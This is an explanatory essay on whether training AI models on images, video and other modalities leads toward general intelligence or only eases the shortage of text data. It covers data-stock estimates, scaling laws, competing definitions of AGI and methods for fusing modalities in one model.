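# Is training on more kinds of data a path to general intelligence, or only a way to get more data?

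## The question and the terms it needs

Multimodal training means training one AI model on several kinds of data, which researchers call modalities. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT were at first trained on text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Their developers have since added photographs, speech, video and recordings of robots at work. They did this largely to make more useful products, since a model that has never trained on images cannot read a chart. But some researchers also hope that training a model on enough modalities will give it general intelligence, which is roughly the all-round competence of a person.

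Suppose a developer has enough computing power to train a model on one trillion more units of data, and can use either text or video. Everyone agrees that the video would help with video tasks, but people disagree about whether the choice matters for other tasks, such as working out from a mechanic's written notes why an engine stalls.

There are two arguments for buying video as training data. The supply argument is that good public text is finite, so developers will need something else to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock at hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, and listed other modalities among the ways to address the shortage. The information argument is that other modalities contain information that text leaves out and that a model needs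 for general intelligence. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) make both arguments in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University. They write that text is "finite and approaching exhaustion" and also "a lossy compression of reality", which drops much of the physics and geometry of whatever people write about. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both support buying video, so we need some terms to tell them apart.

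### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are mostly pieces of words. Villalobos and colleagues count about 0.8 English words per token. Pictures have to become tokens too. Usually a separate network, called an encoder, turns a picture into a sequence of lists of numbers, which the model reads in place of word pieces. In a simpler scheme, the developer cuts the picture into small squares and feeds the model the colour values of each. Video can go in as a series of still frames.

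A model's designers choose how many tokens represent an image. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a forecast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, mentions a model that uses 1,024 tokens per image. Its central guess is that once encoders improve, an image or a second of video will take the equivalent of 22 text tokens. At those rates, a trillion tokens is either about one billion images or about 45 billion. So "a trillion tokens of video" does not specify a fixed amount of video, and Epoch AI concedes that visual data is hard to convert into an equivalent amount of text.

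Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For text, the task is next-token prediction: the model sees the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and then adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that the token that did follow becomes likelier. The loss measures how badly the model predicted:

loss = −Σ log p(token i | all the tokens before it)

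If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 99 per cent, it adds 0.01. Training needs no labels, so almost any text can be used. A model can learn a good deal from this simple task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of *coffee* and *tea*. Both words often appear near *drink*, *sip* and *brew*, so a model can infer that they are related without being told.

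Developers often set a different task for images. Tong and colleagues, for instance, add noise to an image, train the model to remove it, and score the result by squared error. The losses on images and text are then in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show which data the model learned more from.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as a model and its data grow. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

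L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added because the model is finite, and the term with D is the loss added because the data is finite. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Returns from adding data diminish quickly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an exponent of about 0.35 in a worked example, and at that value, halving the data term takes about seven times as much data.

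Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. They advised enlarging the model and the dataset in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the computing should use twice the data. The usual rule of thumb from their work is 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that training computing grows about fourfold a year, which would require doubling the data every year. The supply argument rests on the gap between that rate and the growth of text on the indexed web, which Villalobos and colleagues assumed to be between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

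The loss in a scaling law is normally measured on passages that the developer took from the same source as the training data but held back from training. Out-of-distribution testing uses material that differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task. Tong and colleagues do both, measuring their models on held-back web text and on a private collection of notes that resembles the web text less. Whether material counts as out-of-distribution depends on what went into training. If a developer adds a million hours of kitchen video, kitchens become familiar, and a good score on them could mean that the model generalises well or only that it has seen a lot of kitchens.

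### What the two arguments predict

In the terms of the scaling law, the supply argument is a claim about D. Video tokens join the text tokens at some discount:

effective D = text tokens + w × video tokens

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call w a cross-modal exchange rate. If w is 1, a video token is as good as a text token; if it is 0.1, ten video tokens are as good as one text token; if it is 0, training on video doesn't help the model with text at all. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) had already measured one kind of data in units of another in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They took models pretrained on a large body of language, trained them further on a smaller target dataset, and calculated how much target data a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call the difference between that amount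 and the size of the target dataset the effective data transferred.

If video only adds to the supply of data, w should be about the same whichever ability one measures, and enough text should always be able to replace the video. Video would then be worth training on only once text had become scarce or expensive.

If the information argument is right, some abilities have no such rate. They would level off no matter how much text was added, then rise again once some video was added. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines the transfer gap as the most that pretraining could contribute to a target task if the pretraining data were infinite. By this measure, text has a ceiling on judging whether a stack of boxes will topple if a model pretrained on infinite text would still do worse than one trained on a modest amount of video.

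The information argument supports a path to general intelligence only if training on video also helps with material that has no pictures, such as the mechanic's notes. If video improved only the answers to questions about video, the argument would still be true but less interesting.

Text contains many physical facts, but they are thinly spread. Somebody has surely written down how a wet rope behaves under load, for example. For such facts the exchange rate would be finite but steep, and if learning them from text took more text than exists, a finite rate would be no better in practice than an infinite one. The rarer the relevant text, then, the harder it is to tell the two arguments apart.

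If a researcher adds images to a fixed amount of text and the model improves, the cause could be the new kind of data or just the larger amount of it. If the model still improves when images replace some of the text and the total number of tokens stays the same, that is stronger evidence that the kind of data matters, particularly if it improves on some abilities and not others. Even then, a small experiment may mislead, because a model trained on little text can learn from images what it would later have learned from more text.

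### What counts as general intelligence

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Researchers still disagree about what AGI means. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rival definitions partly by whether a system must be able to *do* many things or to *learn* to do them. The choice of definition can decide, before any experiment, whether training on other modalities counts as progress toward AGI.

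The most familiar standard for general intelligence is breadth of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it on ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. Visual and auditory processing are two of the ten, so a model that handles only text cannot score above 80 per cent, and it loses more on the parts of working memory that involve pictures and sounds. This definition therefore makes images and audio necessary whether or not they make a model reason better. Robot recordings earn no points directly, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they count motor movements among the outputs a system should be able to produce. A general weakness of breadth definitions, as *Artificial Adaptive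 Intelligence* (2026) points out, is that a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to satisfying them.

François Chollet proposed a different standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into skill at new tasks, allowing for how hard those tasks are. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with unlimited training data. By this standard, a trillion tokens of video counts against a model's efficiency. The video makes the model more intelligent only if the model then learns unfamiliar tasks from fewer examples, and by more than the extra experience would explain. The standard is hard to apply because one must first decide what counts as learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* asks whether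 picking up a task from examples in a prompt qualifies, and warns that sufficiently broad pretraining can simulate learning.

Another standard for general intelligence is competence in the physical world. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel (2025) holds that any complete definition must cover problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. Spiegel notes that one can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way. Text alone almost certainly falls short of this standard. But Spiegel argues that combining models of language, vision and action will fail too, and that interaction with an environment has to come first. So one can accept that text leaves out something essential and still reject multimodal training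 as the remedy.

Others think general intelligence doesn't require a body. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they cite Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, as a reason not to require motor abilities. If they are right, more modalities might extend general intelligence but are not needed to reach it. But their conclusion is weak evidence that text alone was enough, because developers had been training leading models on images for some years.

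Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists who don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, in their example, is superb at chess compared with other people but poor compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that all three are limited in practice, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They would rather measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks that matter, which is closer to Chollet's approach than to a checklist of abilities.

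Suppose training on video raised a model's scores on questions about pictures, but did not make it quicker at learning new tasks or enable a robot running it to make coffee. That would count as progress towards AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring but not under Chollet's, and the machine would still fail Wozniak's test.

### The links in the case

The full case for multimodal scaling, from more kinds of data to general intelligence, has five links.

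1. **Enough data exists.** There must be enough usable images, audio and video to make a real difference to the total. For the information argument the kind of data matters more than the amount, and recordings of physical action are far scarcer than film.

2. **One model can absorb it.** Training on pictures must not damage a model's command of text, or use so much computing that the developer would have done better to spend it elsewhere.

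3. **Learning transfers.** What a model learns from one modality must improve its performance in another. Epoch AI, whose forecast otherwise relies heavily on visual data, calls the benefit to language more speculative and notes how little research there is on it.

4. **Coverage yields generalisation.** Coverage means how much of the range of possible things and combinations the training data contains. Widening it must help with cases that remain outside, beyond turning some of them into familiar ones.

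5. **Prediction yields understanding.** A model that gets very good at predicting its data must thereby acquire a usable grasp of what produced the data. Supporters argue that good prediction is a form of compression and that compression at this level requires understanding. Spiegel's reply is that if some trick is easier to learn than a model of the world and predicts just as well, training will likely produce the trick.

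The supply argument depends only on the first three links. If a reasonable amount of video can replace some of the text used to train a language model, then video is a useful substitute, whether or not it adds to the model's understanding. The claim that more kinds of data are a path to general intelligence depends on all five links, at least under the more demanding definitions. Someone who gave each link an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, would give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. But the links are not independent, and most of them can hold partly. For example, training on video might help a lot with spatial reasoning and not at all with algebra. A developer would then want some video, though perhaps much less than the supply argument implies.

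## How the shortage of text became a reason to train on images and video

The first step in the argument, that enough data exists, relies largely on one set of estimates. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published a forecast of when text would run out. They revised it in 2024 with much larger figures, which are used here. Nobody keeps a list of everything on the web, so they estimated its size indirectly.

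### How much data there is

They began with Google. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 200 million results for it, then Google's index holds about 200 billion pages. They did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and settled on 250 billion pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive from which developers build most open datasets, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

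250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion. They estimated the size of the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, from the amount of text people upload. They put that amount at 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled it to the number of internet users in other years, and added up the yearly totals.

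| Source | Estimate (trillion tokens) | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

The last two rows are much rougher estimates than the others. The image row corresponds to about a trillion photographs a year for ten years, at 30 tokens each, a compromise between three tokens, which is a low estimate of the information in an image, and the hundreds that encoders typically use. Many of those photographs exist only on people's phones, so the row overstates what a developer could download.

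Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate for video on YouTube, where people upload 500 hours every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They took ten years of uploads and divided by 0.07, because YouTube has about 7 per cent of internet traffic. Their table gives a total of 1,350 trillion tokens, which fits a rate of 10 tokens per second of video. However, they write that a second is equivalent to 30 tokens, which would make the total about 4,050 trillion.

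Much of the text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from other researchers' filtering experiments that a developer can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. They then scaled the total up because a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. After both adjustments, Epoch AI, where most of them worked, put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already counts repeated text, so a developer who plans to repeat data can't add the benefit again.

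### When text would run out

Language datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, when the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues projected future growth by averaging two estimates, one based on this trend and the other on how much data the available computing could use at 20 tokens per parameter. On their median projection, a single training run uses the whole stock of text in 2028, and Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Developers can make models cheaper to run by training smaller ones on more data than the 20-token ratio suggests, but this brings the date forward. At five times that ratio, the stock lasts until 2027.

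The earlier paper *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) made a more alarming forecast: high-quality text would run out around 2024, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that half had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can be trained repeatedly on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five. In April 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire stock in the old estimate.

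Better filtering could move the date again, so the forecast needs checking against what developers have done since. Epoch AI lists the training dataset of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 18 trillion tokens in September 2024 and that of Qwen3 at 36 trillion in April 2025. Meta's Llama 4, which trained partly on images, used 30 trillion. Training datasets grew 2.4-fold in a year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, the rate Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

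Not every developer kept up. Moonshot used 16 trillion tokens for Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fully open model, released with its data and code, that builds on 15 trillion tokens of text in over 1,000 languages. The one huge figure on Epoch AI's list is 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. I put little weight on that figure because the list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, and it doesn't mark either number as disclosed or estimated.

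If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year since Llama 3, they would now hold about 150 trillion tokens. Outsiders can't check whether they do, because several leading companies don't publish the sizes of their datasets. Qwen3's dataset has 36 trillion tokens, which is already between 20 and 70 per cent of the good, unrepeated text on the indexed web, and that is enough to make the shortage a practical concern.

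The supply of human text looks tighter than the totals suggest, for two reasons. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, so the web can grow without human writing growing as fast. The shortage is worse outside English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, puts Chinese at 1.3 per cent of web content, which would be under 7 trillion tokens of the indexed web before filtering. The Chinese government now has a plan to build national datasets.

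### How much time images and video would buy

Suppose a developer could train on every image and video in the table as well as the indexed web. The stock would grow by a factor of

(510 + 300 + 1,350) ÷ 510 ≈ 4.2

That is about two doublings. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they use up the addition in

log 4.2 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 1.6 years

At the faster growth rate given with Epoch AI's list of models, 3.7-fold a year, the added data lasts about 13 months. With the video figure corrected to 4,050 trillion, it lasts longer, but still only about two and a half years at the slower rate.

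All of this assumes that a video token is worth as much as a text token. If image and video tokens are worth only a tenth as much, together they equal 165 trillion text tokens and would delay the shortage by about four months. A developer would also have to use some of the computing power to teach the model the video itself, and vision needs more data than language does.

The estimates cited for the shortage of text suggest that images and video would do little to relieve it. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that current stocks of both are too small to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI was a little more hopeful in a later forecast, and thought other modalities might triple the data available for training. Its estimate for 2030, with everything included, ranges from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a factor of fifty.

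People can make more video much more easily than they can write more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By contrast, manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce over a thousand times the existing stock of video. Much of that video would show very little, because many of the cameras would be in people's pockets, but it would still add to the token count.

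### Why a stock in tokens does not measure information

With video, the developer chooses a frame rate as well as the number of tokens per image. Tong and colleagues shrink every frame to 224 by 224 pixels. In one version of their model, each token is a square patch 14 pixels wide, so a frame has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Patches twice as wide would give 64. They sample one frame per second, and using all 24 or so frames in each second of a typical video would multiply the token count by about 24.

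Here is the same footage, Villalobos and colleagues' ten years of video, at different rates:

| How one counts a second of video | Tokens per second | Stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that fits the published table | 10 | 1,350 |
| Epoch AI's later central guess | 22 | 2,970 |
| Rate that Villalobos and colleagues state | 30 | 4,050 |
| One frame, 28-pixel patches | 64 | 8,650 |
| One frame, 14-pixel patches | 256 | 34,600 |
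| 24 frames, 14-pixel patches | 6,144 | 830,000 |

In the last row, there is over 1,600 times as much video as text on the indexed web, but the increase from earlier rows comes from counting more tokens for the same footage. These extra tokens do little to relieve the shortage. Most of them describe a frame almost identical to the one before it, so a model can predict them easily and learns little from them.

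One could instead count only what the model can't predict, which would be closer to the technical meaning of information. But some unpredictable details are useless, such as the exact flicker of leaves in the wind or the random noise in a camera's sensor. Most of a model's training could go toward predicting such details without making it any better at judging whether a shelf will hold.

The number of tokens in a dataset can be a misleading guide to its value for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics produce the equivalent of about a million trillion tokens a year, around a thousand times their estimates for text, images and video. Developers who went by token count alone would train chatbots mainly on telescope readings and DNA sequences. Villalobos and colleagues don't recommend this, because the data is noisy and highly repetitive and nobody knows how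 much it would help with language.

### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun, who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist and is a senior author of Tong and colleagues' study, has a well-known argument for video that starts from raw quantity. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. In the version that LeCun posted in 2024, each fibre carries about 10 bytes a second:

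16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at LeCun's count of two bytes per token. So the child had taken in 50 times as much data, nearly all of it before learning to read. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from the senses, and that no amount of text will take a model to human-level intelligence.

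The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumptions used to calculate it. In later talks, LeCun used one byte a second for each fibre and a larger language model, and the totals for the child and the model came out about equal. At the conversion rate that Villalobos and colleagues state, 30 tokens a second, the child's 16,000 hours (about 58 million seconds) come to 1.7 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on nearly 9,000 times as many.

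One objection to the comparison is that the optic nerve's signal is highly redundant, since a bedroom wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Defenders reply that a system learning by prediction needs some redundancy. As a child walks around a chair, the changing views are related because the chair has a fixed shape, and a learner can discover the shape from that relation. If everything were unpredictable, there would be nothing to learn. I find this reply convincing, but it makes the argument depend on the kind of structure in the data and much less on the number of bytes.

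People blind from birth are a harder test of LeCun's argument. They receive almost none of the data he counted, yet they can reach normal intelligence and speak fluently. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight at about the age of one, held Isaac Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge. If human intelligence depended on data from the eyes, blind people should be severely impaired.

Blind children use their other senses to learn about objects and space. In a study from the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman asked a blind three-year-old to "look up", and the child raised both hands. Sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. The blind child had attached the word "look" to touch. A language model trained only on text has no senses to learn from. So blindness shows that human intelligence doesn't require vision, but not that a mind could do without any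 contact with the physical world.

The comparison does point to a real puzzle, because a four-year-old has heard tens of millions of words at most and a language model reads trillions. Something makes up for the difference, but it can't be vision alone, because blind children also learn to talk from tens of millions of words. It may be other senses, the chance to act on things and find out what happens, or a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. A developer can get only some of these by adding video.

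### Other ways round the shortage

If the problem is only a shortage of text, video has to compete with the other remedies.

The simplest is to repeat the text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, which found that repetition and added computer code could each make up for losing as much as 75 per cent of the text. Returns diminish with each pass, however. The experiments suggest that repetition can at best make a dataset act as though it were 3 to 15 times larger, and Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five, because going further would waste too much computing. Even so, a fivefold gain is larger than the 4.2-fold gain from all the images and video, and a developer doesn't have to find out whether it transfers. (The usable stock of 300 trillion already includes it.)

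A developer could also keep the dataset fixed and make the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues, using the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues with revised constants, estimate that progress could then continue for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off. Developers would have to increase computing by 100 to 1,000 times to get the gains that an increase of up to 100 times would give with unlimited data.

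Private messages and social media posts would add perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues think this text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, roughly as long as images and video would. They also think that using it would gravely violate people's privacy.

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, has no obvious limit. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose the rarer parts of human writing and become increasingly uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. The early successes came where a program could check the output. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic examples. By early 2026 the method was ordinary enough to be taught in a university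 course. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture at Berkeley by an NVIDIA researcher, covers synthetic code and reasoning as ways to give a model new abilities during pretraining.

Reinforcement learning goes further by requiring no new human text, only problems and a reliable way to check the answers. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. AlphaZero learned chess this way by playing against itself. The method works well for proofs and computer programs, but it is much harder to apply to questions such as whether an essay is wise or a repair will last, where there may be no quick check.

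If the only problem with text is that it is scarce, then repetition, synthetic data and reinforcement learning are alternatives to video, and some of them look cheaper. But if text leaves out something that a model needs, rereading it won't help, and neither will text written by a model that learned only from text. A program that checks answers can add something new by correcting the model's mistakes, but only if the program contains the relevant facts. A proof checker, for example, contains the rules of logic but no facts about how wet ropes behave. The more these alternatives succeed, therefore, the more the case for video depends on the argument that text lacks information a model needs.

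### What developers give as their reason

The best-known statement about the shortage comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but data does not: "we have but one internet". Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI". *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, Computing's report, describes the next step as agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) supported by synthetic data, which isn't a recommendation to train on video.

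Tong and colleagues cite Sutskever when they write that text is running out, and they propose training on video. They describe the visual world as "an endless stream of signal", though the recordings of it that Villalobos and colleagues counted are finite. The shortage is their second reason. Their main one is the information argument, which would still hold if the supply of text doubled.

Most developers began adding images before text was scarce. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI lists it as a language and vision model with a dataset of about 4.9 trillion tokens. By the estimates above, that was at most a tenth of the good text on the indexed web. The Apertus developers also had plenty of public text left when they added images and audio. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion further tokens of text, images and audio, and their 70-billion-parameter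 model on about 2 trillion.

By 2026 image input was standard. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2.5 as recent open models that accept images and video but produce only text. This is consistent with developers wanting more useful products, which they would have wanted even with unlimited text to train on.

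## How one model is trained on several kinds of data, and what it costs

More data is useful only if one model can learn from all of it, which is the second step in the argument for multimodal scaling. A sentence is a short list of items from a fixed vocabulary, while a small photograph is a grid of about 150,000 colour values with no vocabulary. Developers can combine the two in one model in several ways, and the choice affects how much of the visual data the model can use and how much its performance on text suffers.

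### From a picture and a sentence to one update

Suppose the training example is a photograph with the caption "a dog asleep on a red sofa". One of the simplest designs, tested at Apple by Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, works roughly as follows.

1. The program shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. A patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.
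2. The program multiplies those 588 numbers by a matrix of parameters. The result is a vector, which here means a list of, say, 2,048 numbers. The matrix starts out random and improves with training.
3. Each token of the caption also gets a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the program looks up in a table.
4. The program puts all the vectors in one sequence, with the patches first and the caption after them.
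5. The sequence goes through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, every position updates its vector with information from other positions. A caption token can use only what comes before it, since otherwise the model could simply copy the answer. A patch can use every other patch in the picture, because a picture has no natural beginning or end.
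6. At each position in the caption, the model predicts the next token. The program computes the loss, works out how a small change to each parameter would alter it, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it.

The last step also trains the visual part of the model. The word "red" is easier to predict if the patch vectors record the colour of the sofa, so the update pushes the matrix in step 2 towards keeping colour. A real update averages over many examples. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 8 million tokens per update in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*.

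### What the model has to predict

In this design only the text counts towards the loss. Wu and colleagues do the same, with larger patches of 32 by 32 pixels. This takes little compute and works well for answering questions about pictures, but it limits the supply of training data. A picture with no text after it gives the model nothing to predict, so the model learns nothing from it. Most of the photographs on people's phones would be useless for training such a model, however many tokens they came to.

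To learn from images alone, the model has to predict the images. One way is to turn each image into a sequence of codes, which the model predicts one at a time, as it does words. A separate network compresses the image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the code for the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. Chameleon and Emu3, two models from 2024, work this way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a codebook of 8,192 entries and turns each image into 1,024 codes.

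Converting an image into codes loses information. Each code is one of 8,192 entries, which takes 13 bits to store, so 1,024 codes take about 1,700 bytes. An uncompressed colour image 256 pixels square takes 196,608 bytes, over a hundred times as much. Much of the lost information is redundant, but details such as the small print on a label could be lost too.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, avoided the codebook by combining next-token prediction for text with diffusion for images, which is the noise-removal task mentioned earlier. Tong and colleagues use a recent variant. If z is the clean image (as vectors), ε is pure noise and t is a random number between 0 and 1, the model receives the mixture

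noisy image = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

and has to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture. The squared error is the image loss, and the total is

loss = text loss + 3 × image loss

where the 3 is a weight they chose to keep training stable. To draw a picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in 25 steps. One awkward side effect is that a caption placed after an image has to be predicted from the noisy version.

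Zhou and colleagues compared their method with Chameleon's, using the same data and nearly the same image compressor for both. Their method matched Chameleon's caption quality with 22 per cent of the computing and its image quality with less than a third. More surprisingly, it reached the same loss on plain text with 50 to 60 per cent of the computing, which suggests that predicting image codes makes it harder for a model to learn language. However, Chameleon also uses a lower learning rate and several network changes to keep training stable, and these may account for part of the gap.

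### Joining trained parts or starting from scratch

Most developers use late fusion, in which they connect a finished language model to a finished image encoder with a small adapter, then continue training on images with text. This reuses all the computing that went into the language model. Wu and colleagues object that the two parts learned separately, from different data and for different purposes, which may limit how well they work together. In native multimodal training, one model learns from all the modalities from the start.

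Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, mostly between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters, to find out whether a separate image encoder helps. They call models with one "late fusion", even if they train the encoder from scratch with the rest of the model. With the same amount of computing, models with and without an encoder reached almost the same loss, and doubling the computing lowered the loss by about 3 per cent for both. Those without an encoder were slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory.

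They also compared training from scratch with starting from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens. On plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures, they estimate that it may need up to a trillion. They conclude that training from scratch could be more efficient once one counts the cost of the original language model. That is fair for a developer with no existing model, but a company that already has a good language model would be paying again to teach a model language.

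Native training has a clearer advantage for research. If a model that started as a language model can understand pictures of kitchens, its knowledge of kitchens may come mostly from text. This is why Tong and colleagues trained their main network from scratch. But their standard image encoder, SigLIP 2, had already learned from images paired with language. Their "visual" tokens therefore probably carry some knowledge from text, and their experiments don't completely separate what the model learned from images from what it learned from text.

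### Competition and synergy

When two modalities share a model, they share its parameters too. Aghajanyan and colleagues gave the possible outcomes names. Two modalities are in competition if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models, each trained on the same amount of its own modality. If the joint model does better, there is synergy. Their scaling law, which they fitted to over 250 training runs, extends the one from Hoffmann and colleagues:

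L(both) = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first term is the average loss of the two separate models. C is the most that the loss could fall because of what the modalities have in common. The last two terms are the loss added because the modalities share a finite model and finite training data. Each pair of modalities has its own constants.

For speech and text, the formula predicted that synergy would overtake competition at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A joint model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, did perform better than separate models for speech and text. Smaller models often learned the modalities one at a time. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stayed flat for around 15,000 updates before it improved again.

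The prediction was good, but it is weak evidence about images. Speech is language, so it has more in common with text than photographs do. The formula also uses the average of the two losses, so a model could show "synergy" while getting worse at text if it improved more on speech. And the formula makes eventual synergy almost inevitable, because the penalties shrink as the model and the data grow, while C stays the same.

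Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, use a formula that treats each direction separately, so that images can affect text differently from how text affects images. They fitted it to 268 runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters, using image codes and next-token prediction. For the effect of images on text, the data part of the formula is

effective text = text tokens × e^(−0.558 × share of images in the mixture)

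A model trained on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, a mixture that is 9 per cent images, learns about as much as it would from 950 billion text tokens alone. Each image token cancels about half a text token, so the exchange rate w defined earlier is about −0.5. In the same mixture, images also reduce the number of parameters effectively available for text by about 4 per cent. Audio had no reliable effect on text.

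The negative rate may come from making the model predict images in such detail. Khandelwal and colleagues found that text data helped the model describe pictures (a coefficient of +0.40) but hindered it in generating them (−0.72). They didn't separate describing from generating when they measured the effect of image data on text. Tong and colleagues, whose models generate images by removing noise, report little harm to text, which suggests the codes may be the cause.

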